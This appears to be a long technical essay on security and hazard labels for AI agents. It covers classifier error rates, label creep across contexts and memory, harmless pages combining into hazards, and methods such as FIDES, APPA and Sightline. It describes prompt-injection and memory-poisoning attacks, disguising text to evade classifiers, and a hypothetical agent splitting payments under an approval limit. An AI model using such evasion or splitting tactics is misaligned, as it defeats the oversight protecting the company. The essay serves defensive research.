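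The last column is probably too pessimistic for a whole company, because most office pages are far from the classification boundary and a classifier would rarely mislabel them. It may be about right for a specialist team's files.

If one document in 1,000 is hazardous and a classifier catches 90% of the hazardous ones, its false positive rate must be below about 0.09% for at least half its flags to be correct. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, about 64% of flags would be correct. But they measured it on chatbot traffic, and nobody knows whether a classifier could match it on a company's internal documents.

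A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, blocking only the pages that both flag would raise precision to about 78% and lower recall to 81%. In practice, the two would often make the same mistakes. For example, both would probably flag a training page on how to recognise invoice fraud. In the final phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the second stage cleared only about half of what the word list had flagged.

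People could review the 1,589 flagged pages in about 53 hours at two minutes a page, whereas reading all 100,000 would take about 3,300 hours. A flagged page is more than 50 times as likely to be hazardous as a page picked at random, so the classifier is still useful for deciding what people should read. But reviewers would never see the ten hazardous pages it missed. And if the framework classified each page only when an agent asked for it, the agent would have to wait for a reviewer whenever a page was flagged, or work without that page.

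### Thresholds and larger classifiers

Most classifiers give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as hazardous. A lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. Larooij and Graus prioritize recall because releasing a sensitive passage can do more harm than hiding a harmless one. For a company's agents, the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

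Let M be the cost of missing a hazardous page and B the cost of needlessly blocking a harmless one. If a page has probability p of being hazardous, blocking it is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, that is, when

p > B ÷ (B + M).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the framework should block any page with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. In the example with 5.7% precision, blocking every flagged page prevents 90 misses and causes about 1,499 needless blocks, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 17 times as bad as a needless block. A miss is surely that bad for instructions on attacking a water plant, but it may well not be for a payment limit that every employee can look up.

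O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed any document with a score above 0.0105. If that score were a true probability, this threshold would be the right one if a miss were about 94 times as bad as a needless removal. The classifier reads a long document in sections and removes the whole document if any section scores too high. A manual of several hundred pages therefore has many more chances to trigger a false alarm than a one-page memo, and if one occurs, people who need the manual lose all of it.

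Larger classifiers make fewer errors, but the improvement so far is too small to solve the problem of rare hazards. Rathi and Radford made their token classifier almost four times as large, and its F₁ rose from 0.877 to 0.894. Earlier, a small model trained on suitable text had beaten a general-purpose model about six times its size. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the larger classifier has five times as many parameters as the smaller one and produces about a fifth fewer false positives. A classifier would have to cut its false positives by a factor of about 17 to go from a 1.5% false positive rate to 0.09%.

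Changes in design have brought bigger gains. Anthropic's rate on real traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two systems, although the first figure measures an increase in refusals and the second measures the share of exchanges flagged. Both systems cover a narrow set of dangers with long written definitions, and Anthropic had a strong reason to invest in them. A company labelling its own handbook would have far fewer examples to learn from, but it could copy Anthropic's practice of writing down both what is permitted and what is forbidden.

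### Changing hazards and disguised text

A classifier may become less accurate over time because the correct labels can change. In *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019) point out that sensitivity depends on circumstances. They give the example of Brexit, which could make British officials' earlier remarks about other countries more sensitive than when they wrote them. A classifier trained on old decisions would still treat those remarks as harmless. Likewise, if a classifier learned to flag a company's payment limit before the payment system could detect split payments, it would keep flagging the limit afterwards.

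Classifiers can also mislabel kinds of text that were missing from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues started with labelled papers that were nearly all scientific, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, articles and exams to prepare the classifier for other styles. But all the training text was in English, and they suspect this is why the classifier removed some harmless French translation exercises, including one about monitoring droughts.

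Writers can also disguise a text by rewording it, which can change a label based on meaning but doesn't affect a provenance label. Anthropic pays people to search for requests that get past its classifiers, and their results suggest that context makes disguise harder. When separate classifiers judged requests and replies, the testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts. When one classifier judged each reply together with the request, they found two in about 226,000. Cunningham and colleagues count about half as many weaknesses per attempt with the single classifier, although two is a very small number to base a rate on.

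Few people who write handbook pages have any reason to disguise them, but an outsider who wants an agent to learn something dangerous does, and so does an employee who is tired of having a useful page blocked. Someone could also add a few alarming terms to a harmless page so that agents can't read it. A manager, for example, could hide an embarrassing report this way without editing the labels. The basketball article suggests that this wouldn't take much skill.

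A good hazard classifier would also be useful to a thief. McDonald and colleagues warn that criminals could use sensitivity classifiers to search public archives for material that reviewers released by mistake, for instance to blackmail someone. Similarly, a thief who had copied a company's intranet could run the company's classifier on it and read the flagged pages first.

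## What happens to labels when an agent combines texts?

A classifier judges one page at a time, but an agent may read dozens of pages for a single task. Anything the agent then writes gets the join of those pages' labels, so one restricted page makes the result restricted. For hazard labels, the join can be too strict, since one flagged page can block a great deal of harmless work. It can also be too lenient, because several pages that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination while their joined label stays ordinary.

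### Why labels rise and never fall

Label creep was a known problem long before language models. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, trace it to the kind of leak in Denning's example, where a program changes one variable only if another has a certain value. A system that checks each assignment while the program runs misses the leak when the program skips the assignment.

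The safe approach is to treat the program as secret from the moment it reads a secret until it finishes. Its label can rise but can't fall, and every value it stores gets a label at least as high as the program's. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. They think it makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use, because results tend to get labels too sensitive for their intended purpose.

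Sabelfeld and Myers preferred to analyse a program's code before anyone runs it. An analyser can examine both the case where the program skips the assignment and the case where it doesn't. It can see that a later line will run in either case, so that line can go back to being public. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so its output inherits every label in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, says that every text eventually has every label as a result, and the framework can't use the labels to tell texts apart.

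Some of this spread is appropriate. If an agent copies a secret into an email, the email should be labeled secret too. *Sightline* (2026) therefore counts a label as label creep only if it comes from an input that did not flow into the agent's tool call.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that if a context's label is too restrictive for some call, no further reading will unblock it, because each new text either leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter. In their example, a customer support agent reads a web page from a public issue tracker and can then no longer write to the company's internal databases. The final label is the same whatever order the agent reads in, but the order still affects which calls the agent can make along the way. For example, it can make a payment before opening a restricted page but not afterwards.

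### One flagged page in the finance office

Suppose the handbook page on payment approvals is flagged as hazardous. The framework lets the finance agent read it, but turns off the payment tool whenever the context is restricted. An employee asks about an overdue invoice.

| Step | What the agent does | Context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the supplier's invoice | Ordinary | Works |
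| 2 | Opens the approvals page | Restricted | Works, but payments are off from now on |
| 3 | Explains that the invoice needs a second signature | Restricted | Works |
| 4 | Saves the supplier's new address, taken from the invoice | Restricted | The note is restricted |
| 5 | Tries to pay a $30 parking bill | Restricted | Blocked |
| 6 | On Thursday, in a new session, loads the note to pay a different invoice | Restricted | Payment blocked |
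| 7 | Saves a note that the payment failed | Restricted | The second note is restricted too |

Only step 3 uses anything from the approvals page. The supplier's address came from an invoice the agent read before opening the page. But the agent wrote the note after opening it, and the framework can't trace the note to specific parts of the context.

The framework could drop the label when the agent saves a note, and Thursday's payment would then go through. But the agent could just as easily have saved the payment limit. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes such a case. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4, in another session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. If the label had been dropped at storage, the framework would have no basis for blocking this.

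A summary is harder to trace than a copy, because the agent is its author. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) consider an attacker who plants pieces of text in web pages and waits for the agent to combine them into a note of its own. A digital signature on the note proves only that the agent wrote it. Ouyang and Hou ran six banking attacks on an agent they had deliberately made vulnerable. All six worked both when the memory had no defence and when it had signatures alone. None worked when the memory also recorded which earlier entries each new entry came from. Six attacks are few, but they show why a label has to follow a text into the agent's own notes. In MemLineage, notes derived from untrusted text stay marked as untrusted through any number of sessions.

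Because the notes persist, so does label creep. A simple framework gives every note from a session the session's strictest label. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, consider this safe but unusable, because one untrusted excerpt from the web taints everything the agent remembers from that session. Clearing the context between tasks would have solved the problem in the parking bill example, but it leaves the notes' labels unchanged.

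### Why a list of results gets one label

An agent can also pick up a restrictive label from a single search. When it searches issues across several repositories, GitHub's server marks the whole result private if any matching repository is private.

GitHub explains this choice in its documentation, *Package ifc*. The result reaches the agent as one block of text, and the enforcement software makes one decision about each attempt to send data out. Once the issues share a context, the model can copy any of them anywhere, so a comment it writes may contain private data even if one of the issues was public. GitHub thinks separate labels could even do harm, because the software might release a "public" item that arrived alongside private data. Separate labels would be useful only if the software could split a result and send its items to different places.

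This reasoning is sound for a check at the exit, but a hazard check at the entrance can do that splitting. It can remove the approvals page from a list of 20 handbook pages and pass on the other 19. If the list had one joined label, the check would have to block all 20, including the page on parking. So a server that supports knowledge-hazard labels should label each item separately, even though the labels of the admitted items merge as soon as the model reads them.

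GitHub treats an empty result as public because it contains no repository data. This is nearly right, but an empty result can still reveal private information. If an agent searches the issues in a private repository for a rival company's name and finds nothing, it learns that no issue there mentions the rival.

### How much the arrangement of agents can help

A company could also divide the work among several agents. Each has its own context, so a label in one doesn't automatically reach the others. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much this helps.

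They ran no language model. In the simulation, agents are points in a network, and a task is a random set of tool calls, some of which need the output of earlier ones. Certain calls bring in data with a high-sensitivity label. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

- An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives labelled context from another agent, has the high label from then on.
- An agent passes on its context when another agent's tool call depends on its output. If the two agents have no direct link, the context takes the shortest route, and every agent on the way gets the label.
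- Nothing lowers a label.

Gregory and colleagues measure the damage as

utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls ÷ all tool calls,

where a call counts as high-sensitivity if it brings in the label or runs under it. They tried a mesh (every agent linked to every other), a ring, a star (all messages go through a central agent), a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. For comparison, they also built an ideal network for each task, with a direct link wherever one agent needs another's output and no other links. A network's excess loss is its loss minus that of the ideal network.

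| What they varied | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task, from 4 to 20 tool calls | 5 agents, 1 sensitive call | Longer tasks had more excess loss, except in the mesh |
| Shape of the network | 5 agents, 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive | Excess loss was about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring; the mesh matched the ideal |
| Number of agents, from 5 to 20 | 20 calls, 10 of them sensitive | More agents meant less loss |
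| Which agents make the sensitive calls | Same as the row above | Giving the sensitive calls to a few agents reduced the loss in every network |

Utility loss was lowest in dense networks, meaning those with a large share of the possible links. In tasks of 20 calls, the Spearman correlation between density and utility loss reached −0.96, though this is based on only nine networks. A value of −1 would mean that the denser of two networks always had the lower loss. Density helps because a sender in a mesh can reach the recipient directly, so nobody else gets the label. In a star, one labelled message through the centre is enough to label whatever context the centre passes on later.

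Somebody has to monitor all those links. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, and calculate that one type needs 70% fewer links than a mesh. That figure is an average over all networks of the type, including those in which some agents can't reach each other. With 5 agents, 70% fewer links would leave three, which is too few to connect them all. The network of this type that the researchers compared with the ring had seven links, 30% fewer than a mesh.

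Utility loss here is only a stand-in for failed work, because a call that runs under a high label may still be allowed. For example, the finance agent could explain the delay in step 3 even though its context was restricted. Utility loss also counts the sensitive calls themselves, so when 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% even if no label spreads. Excess loss avoids this second problem because the sensitive calls are the same in every network.

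Even the ideal network had losses beyond the sensitive calls, because labels travel along links that the task needs. For example, a company could have one agent read the handbook and another make payments. The paying agent's context stays ordinary if it needs only the invoice, but if it has to ask whether a second signature is due, the answer carries the handbook's label into that context, and rearranging the agents won't prevent this. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss and that agents also need a way to lower labels.

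Kravchenko and colleagues have some evidence from real models. Their benchmark, Bench-Corp, contains 20 multi-step office scenarios designed to strain agents with accumulating labels. With their full system, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its attempts. When it could not do restricted reading in a separate, disposable context, it completed 56.5%. Without suggestions for getting past a block, it completed 35%, though some of those suggestions concerned missing approvals rather than creep. The blocks in this experiment made the agent fail whole tasks, but ordinary office work would probably suffer less than scenarios chosen for this purpose.

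### How classifier errors accumulate

Gregory and colleagues' simulation takes every label as correct, whereas a classifier would also flag some harmless pages. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless pages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it leaves n harmless pages alone is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table uses the two rates from the discussion of classifiers, the hypothetical 1.5% and the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on chatbot traffic.

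| Harmless pages read | Chance of a false flag at 1.5% | Chance of a false flag at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 53% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 95% | 9.5% |

At 1.5%, an agent has an even chance of meeting a false flag after about 46 pages. At 0.05%, it takes nearly 1,400.

The harm from a false flag depends on what the framework does with flagged pages. Suppose the agent looks at 50 harmless pages, needs three of them, and finishes by making a payment.

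- **If the framework refuses flagged pages**, the task fails only when one of the three needed pages gets a false flag. At 1.5% the chance is 1 − 0.985³, or about 4%.
- **If the framework admits flagged pages and then turns off payments**, the task fails when any of the 50 pages gets a false flag, so the chance is 53%.

The gap between refusal and the restriction widens as the run gets longer. Refusal loses f × n pages on average, so doubling the run doubles the loss. Under the restriction, a flag affects everything that comes after it. If the agent tries to make one payment after each page, the expected number of blocked payments is the sum of 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ for k from 1 to n. With 50 pages and a 1.5% flag rate, the restriction blocks about 15 of the 50 payments on average, while refusal loses less than one page. With 100 pages, the restriction blocks about 49 of the 100 payments.

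However, refusing a flagged page isn't always better than reading it under restriction. If the page was wrongly flagged, an agent that only answers questions loses nothing by reading it under restriction, because it has no payment tool to give up. Refusing the page might leave the agent without the one page it needed.

The errors in a real office wouldn't be independent, since an agent tends to read many pages on the same subject. Suppose 5 of every 100 runs are about payments, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the pages in those runs and none in the others. The average rate is still 1.5%, but 95 runs have no false flags and the other five almost certainly have at least one. Across the company, about 5% of runs are affected, which is much better than 53%.

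Even a perfect classifier would cause some label creep. If one page in 1,000 is hazardous, about 5% of runs that read 50 random pages will include a hazardous page. The restriction will then cover all later work in those runs, though most of that work has nothing to do with the hazard.

Restricted labels also build up in an agent's memory. Suppose 10% of an agent's stored notes are restricted and it loads five notes at random at the start of each session. About 41% of its sessions will start out restricted (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and every note it saves in those sessions will be restricted too. New notes are therefore restricted more often than old ones, so the restricted share keeps growing even if the agent never opens another flagged page. Unless somebody lowers or deletes labels, nearly the whole memory ends up restricted.

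Missed hazards accumulate by the same formula. Suppose seven pages each contain the payment limit and the classifier catches each one 90% of the time. An agent that tries all seven has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of reading at least one, which is enough to learn the limit. Repetition therefore weakens a read check even when the classifier's recall is high.

### Harmless parts, dangerous whole

A framework can also miss a hazard when the classifier has made no mistake at all. Suppose the finance agent reads three pages:

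- a memo reminding staff that the finance director signs all large payments;
- an organisation chart that names the director's deputy;
- a shared calendar that shows the director on holiday for two weeks in August.

A reasonable reviewer could label each of the three pages ordinary, but together they reveal whom a thief should impersonate and when, which is much of what made the approvals page hazardous. The join of three ordinary labels is ordinary, so the framework lets the agent read all three pages and keep its payment tool.

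Provenance labels don't have this problem, because the possible writers of a combined text are exactly the possible writers of its parts:

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

For hazards, the join gives only a lower limit:

hazard(x) ⊔ hazard(y) ⊑ hazard(x + y).

The right-hand side can be strictly higher, because two texts together sometimes let a reader do something that neither allows alone. The earlier shortcut of checking each new page separately as it arrives is therefore unreliable. It relies on Denning's second condition for joins. That condition holds mathematically, but it doesn't guarantee that the join describes what the model can do with both pages.

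The US government has separate rules for these two situations. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person who summarises classified documents must carry their markings forward to the summary. If the sources have different declassification dates, the summary normally gets the latest one, which works like a join. The person writing the summary needs no authority to classify anything.

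The order treats compilations of unclassified items differently. Officials may classify a compilation if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't reveal and that meets the usual standards for classification. The rule would fit the finance office quite well, since none of the three pages connects the deputy to large payments in August. But somebody has to notice the connection, and the labels on the individual items won't help with that.

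One objection to the rule is that an adversary who can get all the parts can combine them without help. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for people who manage classified material, grants that it might seem obvious that nobody should classify a compilation of unclassified items. It also advises classifying only what can be kept from an adversary. If the objection is right, the mistake was to leave every part unrestricted. If the company restricted the calendar, for instance, the thief would not know when to strike.

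That would work, but it would bring back label creep. An agent probably opens the calendar whenever it schedules a meeting, so a restricted label on the calendar would restrict most of the agent's work. Labelling the combination is more precise, if the framework can detect the combination when it appears.

### What databases can check and documents can't

Database designers have worked on this problem for decades. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) dates it to 1982 at the latest. Early research concerned databases that held both secret and unclassified records, where a user might combine the answers to several permitted queries to work out something secret.

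*Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) quotes official US definitions of two versions of the problem. In the aggregation problem, a collection of data needs a higher security level than any of its elements. In the inference problem, users deduce higher-level information from the lower-level data they can see. In the paper's example, two databases have no obvious military value separately, but together they reveal that a CF-18 fighter pilot is currently unavailable for combat.

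An inference often depends on a general rule that connects the records. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, describe a table of warships and their weapons in which a user is allowed to see only some of the rows. A user who also knows that every warship carries the same weapons can work out three of the hidden rows. They argue that the security levels have to take such rules into account.

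A user can even infer from a rule that a hidden record exists. *Cover Story Management* (2014) gives the example of an unclassified user who can see that Dupont is an employee and that every employee has a salary, but can't see a salary for Dupont. The user can conclude that the database contains a hidden salary record for Dupont, much as a refused read can reveal that a restricted document exists.

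A database designer can write down the rules that connect the records and work out which hidden records follow from the visible ones, but nobody could write down all the rules that connect the pages of a company's intranet. A language model also draws on a great deal of general knowledge, such as the fact that a deputy usually signs while a director is away. A more capable model will presumably infer more from the same pages, so a combination that was harmless with last year's model may be hazardous with its replacement.

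A company can't label every combination in advance either. With 100,000 pages there are about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion sets of three. The framework would instead have to judge the whole context each time a page arrives, and admit the page x only if

hazard(context + x) ⊑ clearance(model).

This requires one check per page, which is manageable, but each check is harder. The classifiers that Souza and colleagues trained on diplomatic cables judged each cable separately, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter judged each training document separately. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier would recognise a dangerous combination spread over 50 pages, most of them irrelevant.

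The result would also depend on the order of reading. An agent that has read the memo and the organisation chart would be refused the calendar, while one that started with the calendar and the chart would be refused the memo. An employee who asked two agents the same question could find each missing a different, apparently harmless page. The agent could also learn from the refusal which page completed the set.

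Dividing the work among agents slows label creep in Gregory and colleagues' simulation, but it makes dangerous combinations harder to catch. If one agent reads the memo, another the chart and a third the calendar, each agent's context is harmless. The combination first appears in the context of the agent that receives their three summaries. A framework that checks only the label on each summary will admit all three because each label is ordinary.

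## Can labels be narrowed or lowered without losing the protection?

In the finance office, an agent that had opened the handbook page on payment approvals could no longer pay an unrelated $30 parking bill. Gregory and colleagues' simulation suggests that rearranging the agents can't prevent all such losses, so a framework also needs ways to remove labels. It could drop the labels of texts that an output didn't use, hide a text and release only a short answer about it, or let a person or program grant exceptions. Researchers developed these methods mainly to prevent prompt injection and leaks of private data. Some also work for hazard labels, but mostly where the aim is to limit what a model does. They work much less well where no model should read the text at all.

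### Dropping the labels of unused texts

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether a model could have given the same answer without the restricted texts:

1. The model answers a prompt with all the retrieved texts, C, in its context. Call the answer y.
2. For each label L′ that is more permissive than the label of C, the framework selects the texts labelled L′ or lower, C(L′). It then calculates how well the model would have predicted y from those texts alone.
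3. The label L′ qualifies if U(y, C) − U(y, C(L′)) ≤ λ. Here U is a score that is higher when the answer surprises the model less, and λ is the largest acceptable loss.
4. The model answers again with only C(L′) in its context. The framework returns the second answer with the label L′ and discards the first.

Suppose a web search returns two pages on the population of New York City, one trusted and one untrusted. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer can be trusted too.

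The fourth step prevents leaks even when the framework wrongly discards a text that mattered. The second answer may be worse, but it can't repeat anything from that text because the second run never had it. The choice of label can still reveal a little, since a reader who sees an ordinary label can infer that the restricted texts would hardly have changed the answer.

Siddiqui and colleagues report in their abstract that their method finds a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. That figure comes from 40 conversations they wrote by hand. A more permissive label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 with a small Llama-2 model and in 19 with a larger one. The method did less well on 3,465 questions about news articles. A more permissive label was possible for only 647 of these, since the strict label was already correct for the rest, and the method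 found it in 57% of the 647 with the small model and 39% with the larger one.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects the texts before the model acts instead of checking an answer afterwards. A screener picks the passages that matter for the next step, and the framework joins their labels into one. It then masks every passage whose label is not allowed to flow to the joined label. The screener is either a language model or a small neural network that examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, during a preliminary run of the agent.

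On the AgentDojo benchmark, this blocked every attack that violated the policy. It reduced completed tasks by at most 3% when the agent was under attack and by 7% to 10% when it wasn't. Running the agent took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. One injection escaped tracking because it was in text mislabelled as trusted, an error that no screener of this kind can correct.

The tool in *Sightline* slows the model much less, adding about 2% to the time it takes to write. It also examines attention, but only decides afterwards which inputs the output used. In a test on an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of label creep. It dropped 3.9% of the labels it should have kept, averaged over episodes. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got past an integrity policy.

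A 3.9% miss rate may be too high for a long task, because a label has to survive every step. If misses were independent and equally likely at each step, a label would survive 20 steps only 45% of the time. *Sightline* also proves that low attention to an input doesn't show that the input went unused, since a text the model barely attends to can still decide the output. The tool's guarantee is therefore statistical. It holds on average if new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, but an attacker could craft inputs that don't.

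The gain may also be modest. In prompts from 2,103 families of open-source projects, only 12% to 14% of inputs went unused. When calibrated to miss about 1% of the labels it should keep, the tool cleared 44% to 66% of those unused inputs, or roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. Agents probably leave more of their context unused. A programmer puts an input into a prompt because the task needs it, whereas an agent's search may return 20 pages of which one is useful.

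| Method | Has the run that produces the final output read the dropped text? | Effect of wrongly dropping a text |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | No, the model runs again without it | The answer may be worse |
| Zhong and colleagues | No, the framework masks it first | The task may fail |
| *Sightline* | Yes | The output loses a label it should have |

### Masking what the model has already read

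From one run to the next, a language model normally keeps only what the framework puts back into its context. If the framework masks the approvals page before the run that pays the parking bill, the model doesn't have the payment limit in that run, even though it did in an earlier one. Under Zhong and colleagues' rules, anything the model wrote from the page is at least as restricted as the page, so the framework masks that too.

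This could solve the parking bill problem. The approvals page is irrelevant to the bill, so the screener leaves it out and the payment tool stays available. But an agent trying to split a large payment to stay under the approval limit needs the page. If the screener keeps the page, the label on the context stops the payment or sends it to a person for confirmation. If the screener masks the page, the model doesn't have the limit. Zhong and colleagues tested only untrusted and private data, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

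Dropping labels afterwards protects less, because the run that makes the payment already has the approvals page in its context. Dropping them can still help when an output is used in another session. For example, if a tool correctly finds that the agent's note of the supplier's address doesn't depend on the approvals page, a later session can load the note and keep its payment tool.

Payments themselves are harder to clear safely. *Sightline* counts an output as using a text if the output visibly reflects the text's contents, and this includes decisions that the text determined. Three language models applied this definition to label the tool's training data. Two payments of $39,000 under a $40,000 limit may look like ordinary invoices, so people or models labeling such cases could easily miss the connection to the text.

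None of these methods works if the aim is to keep every model from reading the text. The first run in Siddiqui and colleagues' method reads everything, and so does the screener or preliminary run in Zhong and colleagues' method. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that a system that knows the required label in advance can skip their search and retrieve only texts at or below that label. A model's clearance is always known in advance, so for a strict hazard label their method amounts to blocking the model from reading any text labeled above its clearance.

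Repeated information causes a different problem. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it. If an IT administrator confirms a command from a public forum, the model can take the command from the administrator's message alone, and its answer is then labeled trusted. This makes sense for a trust label, because the administrator has vouched for the command.

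With hazard labels, the same rule can spread a classifier's mistake. Suppose the classifier flags the approvals page but misses a memo that repeats the limit. The model can give the same answer from the memo alone, so the framework marks the answer as ordinary, even though the limit is still just as useful to a thief. One missed page is enough to clear every answer it supports, including answers the agent first found on the flagged page.

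### Short answers from hidden text

When FIDES hides a text in a variable and has a quarantined model answer questions about it, the main model still needs to learn enough to choose its next step. Costa and colleagues therefore add a type to each label, and order the types by how much information a value can carry:

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A label has the form (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. The framework combines two labels by joining each part separately. A policy can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action but forbid untrusted free text from doing so. The software that generates the quarantined model's output allows only values the type permits, so the model can't return anything else.

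FIDES can check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar as follows:

1. The main model calls the mail tool, and the framework stores the emails in a variable.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request.
3. The main model opens the yes-or-no answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the main model doesn't open.
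5. The main model passes the second variable to the calendar tool.

Someone who wrote one of the emails could cause a false "yes" or put a wrong date in the calendar. But a single yes or no can't contain an instruction such as "forward the mailbox to this address".

The table compares FIDES with Costa and colleagues' basic agent, which hides nothing. It gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

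| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES recovered a good part of the lost work, except in travel. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so hiding text didn't help there, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These experiments left out the restriction to fixed types, so they don't test whether short answers protect a secret.

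Hiding text can also lead the main model to decide without reading it. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction amounts were visible, but the descriptions were hidden. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. This broke no rule, since only trusted data had influenced the decision, but a person would probably have checked what the payment was for.

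GPT-4o and o1 are old models by now, and Costa and colleagues expected better models to bring FIDES closer to its ideal performance. More recent results are mixed. Kravchenko and colleagues set up two versions of FIDES, one that only tracks labels and one that also hides text and uses a quarantined model. They ran both on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks on known dangers to agents. Under ordinary instructions, the version that hides text completed fewer tasks with all three models:

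| Model | Labels only | Labels and hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.8% | 40.0% |

The version with hidden text also used extra instructions and tools, so hiding the text may not explain the whole drop. Kravchenko and colleagues' own system, APPA, completed 64% to 76% of the same tasks, but they chose the policies for all the systems. They left out AgentDojo because frontier models now resist its planted instructions without any defence.

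Programming languages offer a stricter way to limit answers to a type. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes *ELBA*, a system in which the model acts by writing a program in Haskell. A type checker examines the program before it runs. If the programmer asked for a whole number, the checker rejects any program that would also open a file or use the network, and the model has to try again. An agent can start a second agent only under the same or tighter limits.

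ELBA completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted data from determining which steps a program takes. ELBA also uses LIO, the Haskell library in which a program has a clearance, so it could probably limit what an agent reads if someone supplied the hazard labels.

### When the short answer is the secret

A type with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits per answer. This limit is a good measure of how little room an attacker has for instructions, but not of how much someone stealing data could learn.

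| Type of answer | Most it can carry | Room for an injected instruction? | What it could reveal from the approvals page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | No | Whether a given payment needs a second signature |
| One of 12 employees | 3.6 bits | No | Who signs in August |
| Whole number from 1 to 100,000 | 16.6 bits | No | The exact payment limit |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Yes | Everything on the page |

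The third row describes a realistic setting. In APPA, the main agent can send a temporary copy of itself to read a restricted text, and the copy can return only an answer in a preset form. The permitted forms include whole numbers within a range, so a form designed to keep out injected instructions could still return the payment limit in a single field.

Costa and colleagues would let a policy treat a low-capacity answer as safe to release. Kravchenko and colleagues are stricter. In APPA, checking the form of an answer doesn't lower its confidentiality label, and whoever runs the system has to decide the label separately. For hazard labels that is clearly the better rule, although it leaves the hard decision to a person.

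Limiting the number of yes-or-no answers protects long texts better than short values such as the payment limit, which 17 answers can reveal. Ten answers can convey only a tiny part of a manual on attacking a water plant, though even one may matter if the model can already supply the rest. The framework would also have to count answers across all agents and sessions, or the model could start a new session and continue.

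Keeping the answer hidden from the main model as well is safer. The quarantined model could copy the deputy's address from the approvals page into a variable, and the main model could pass that variable to the mail tool without reading it, requesting a signature from someone whose name never enters its context. This works when the next step is the same whatever the variable contains, as when the agent's plan already includes getting a signature.

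APPA's temporary copy needs its own limits because the framework can discard everything the copy read when it finishes, but can't undo what the copy did. A copy that kept access to the payment tool could read the approvals page, split a payment and then return a harmless answer.

### Exceptions for a single action

When a policy in APPA blocks an action, a person, a fixed rule or another model may approve it. The approval covers only that exact call and leaves the context's label unchanged. If the finance director approves the $30 parking bill, for example, the agent needs a new approval for the next payment, and an attacker who controls the agent can't reuse the first one or change the amount. Each approver also has preset limits, which apply even if a model approves too readily.

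Such exceptions suit actions better than reading. A payment happens once, and the person approving it can check the amount and recipient. A page that the framework admits stays in the context for every later step unless something masks it, so whoever approves it would have to imagine everything the agent might do with it.

People tire of approval requests, so a framework should request approval only when necessary. In Zhong and colleagues' 37 tasks with private data, requesting approval before every tool call led to unnecessary requests in 30% of cases. The language-model screener reduced this to 8%. It also missed 11% of the cases that needed approval, but because of the masking, those mistakes led to missing information instead of leaks.

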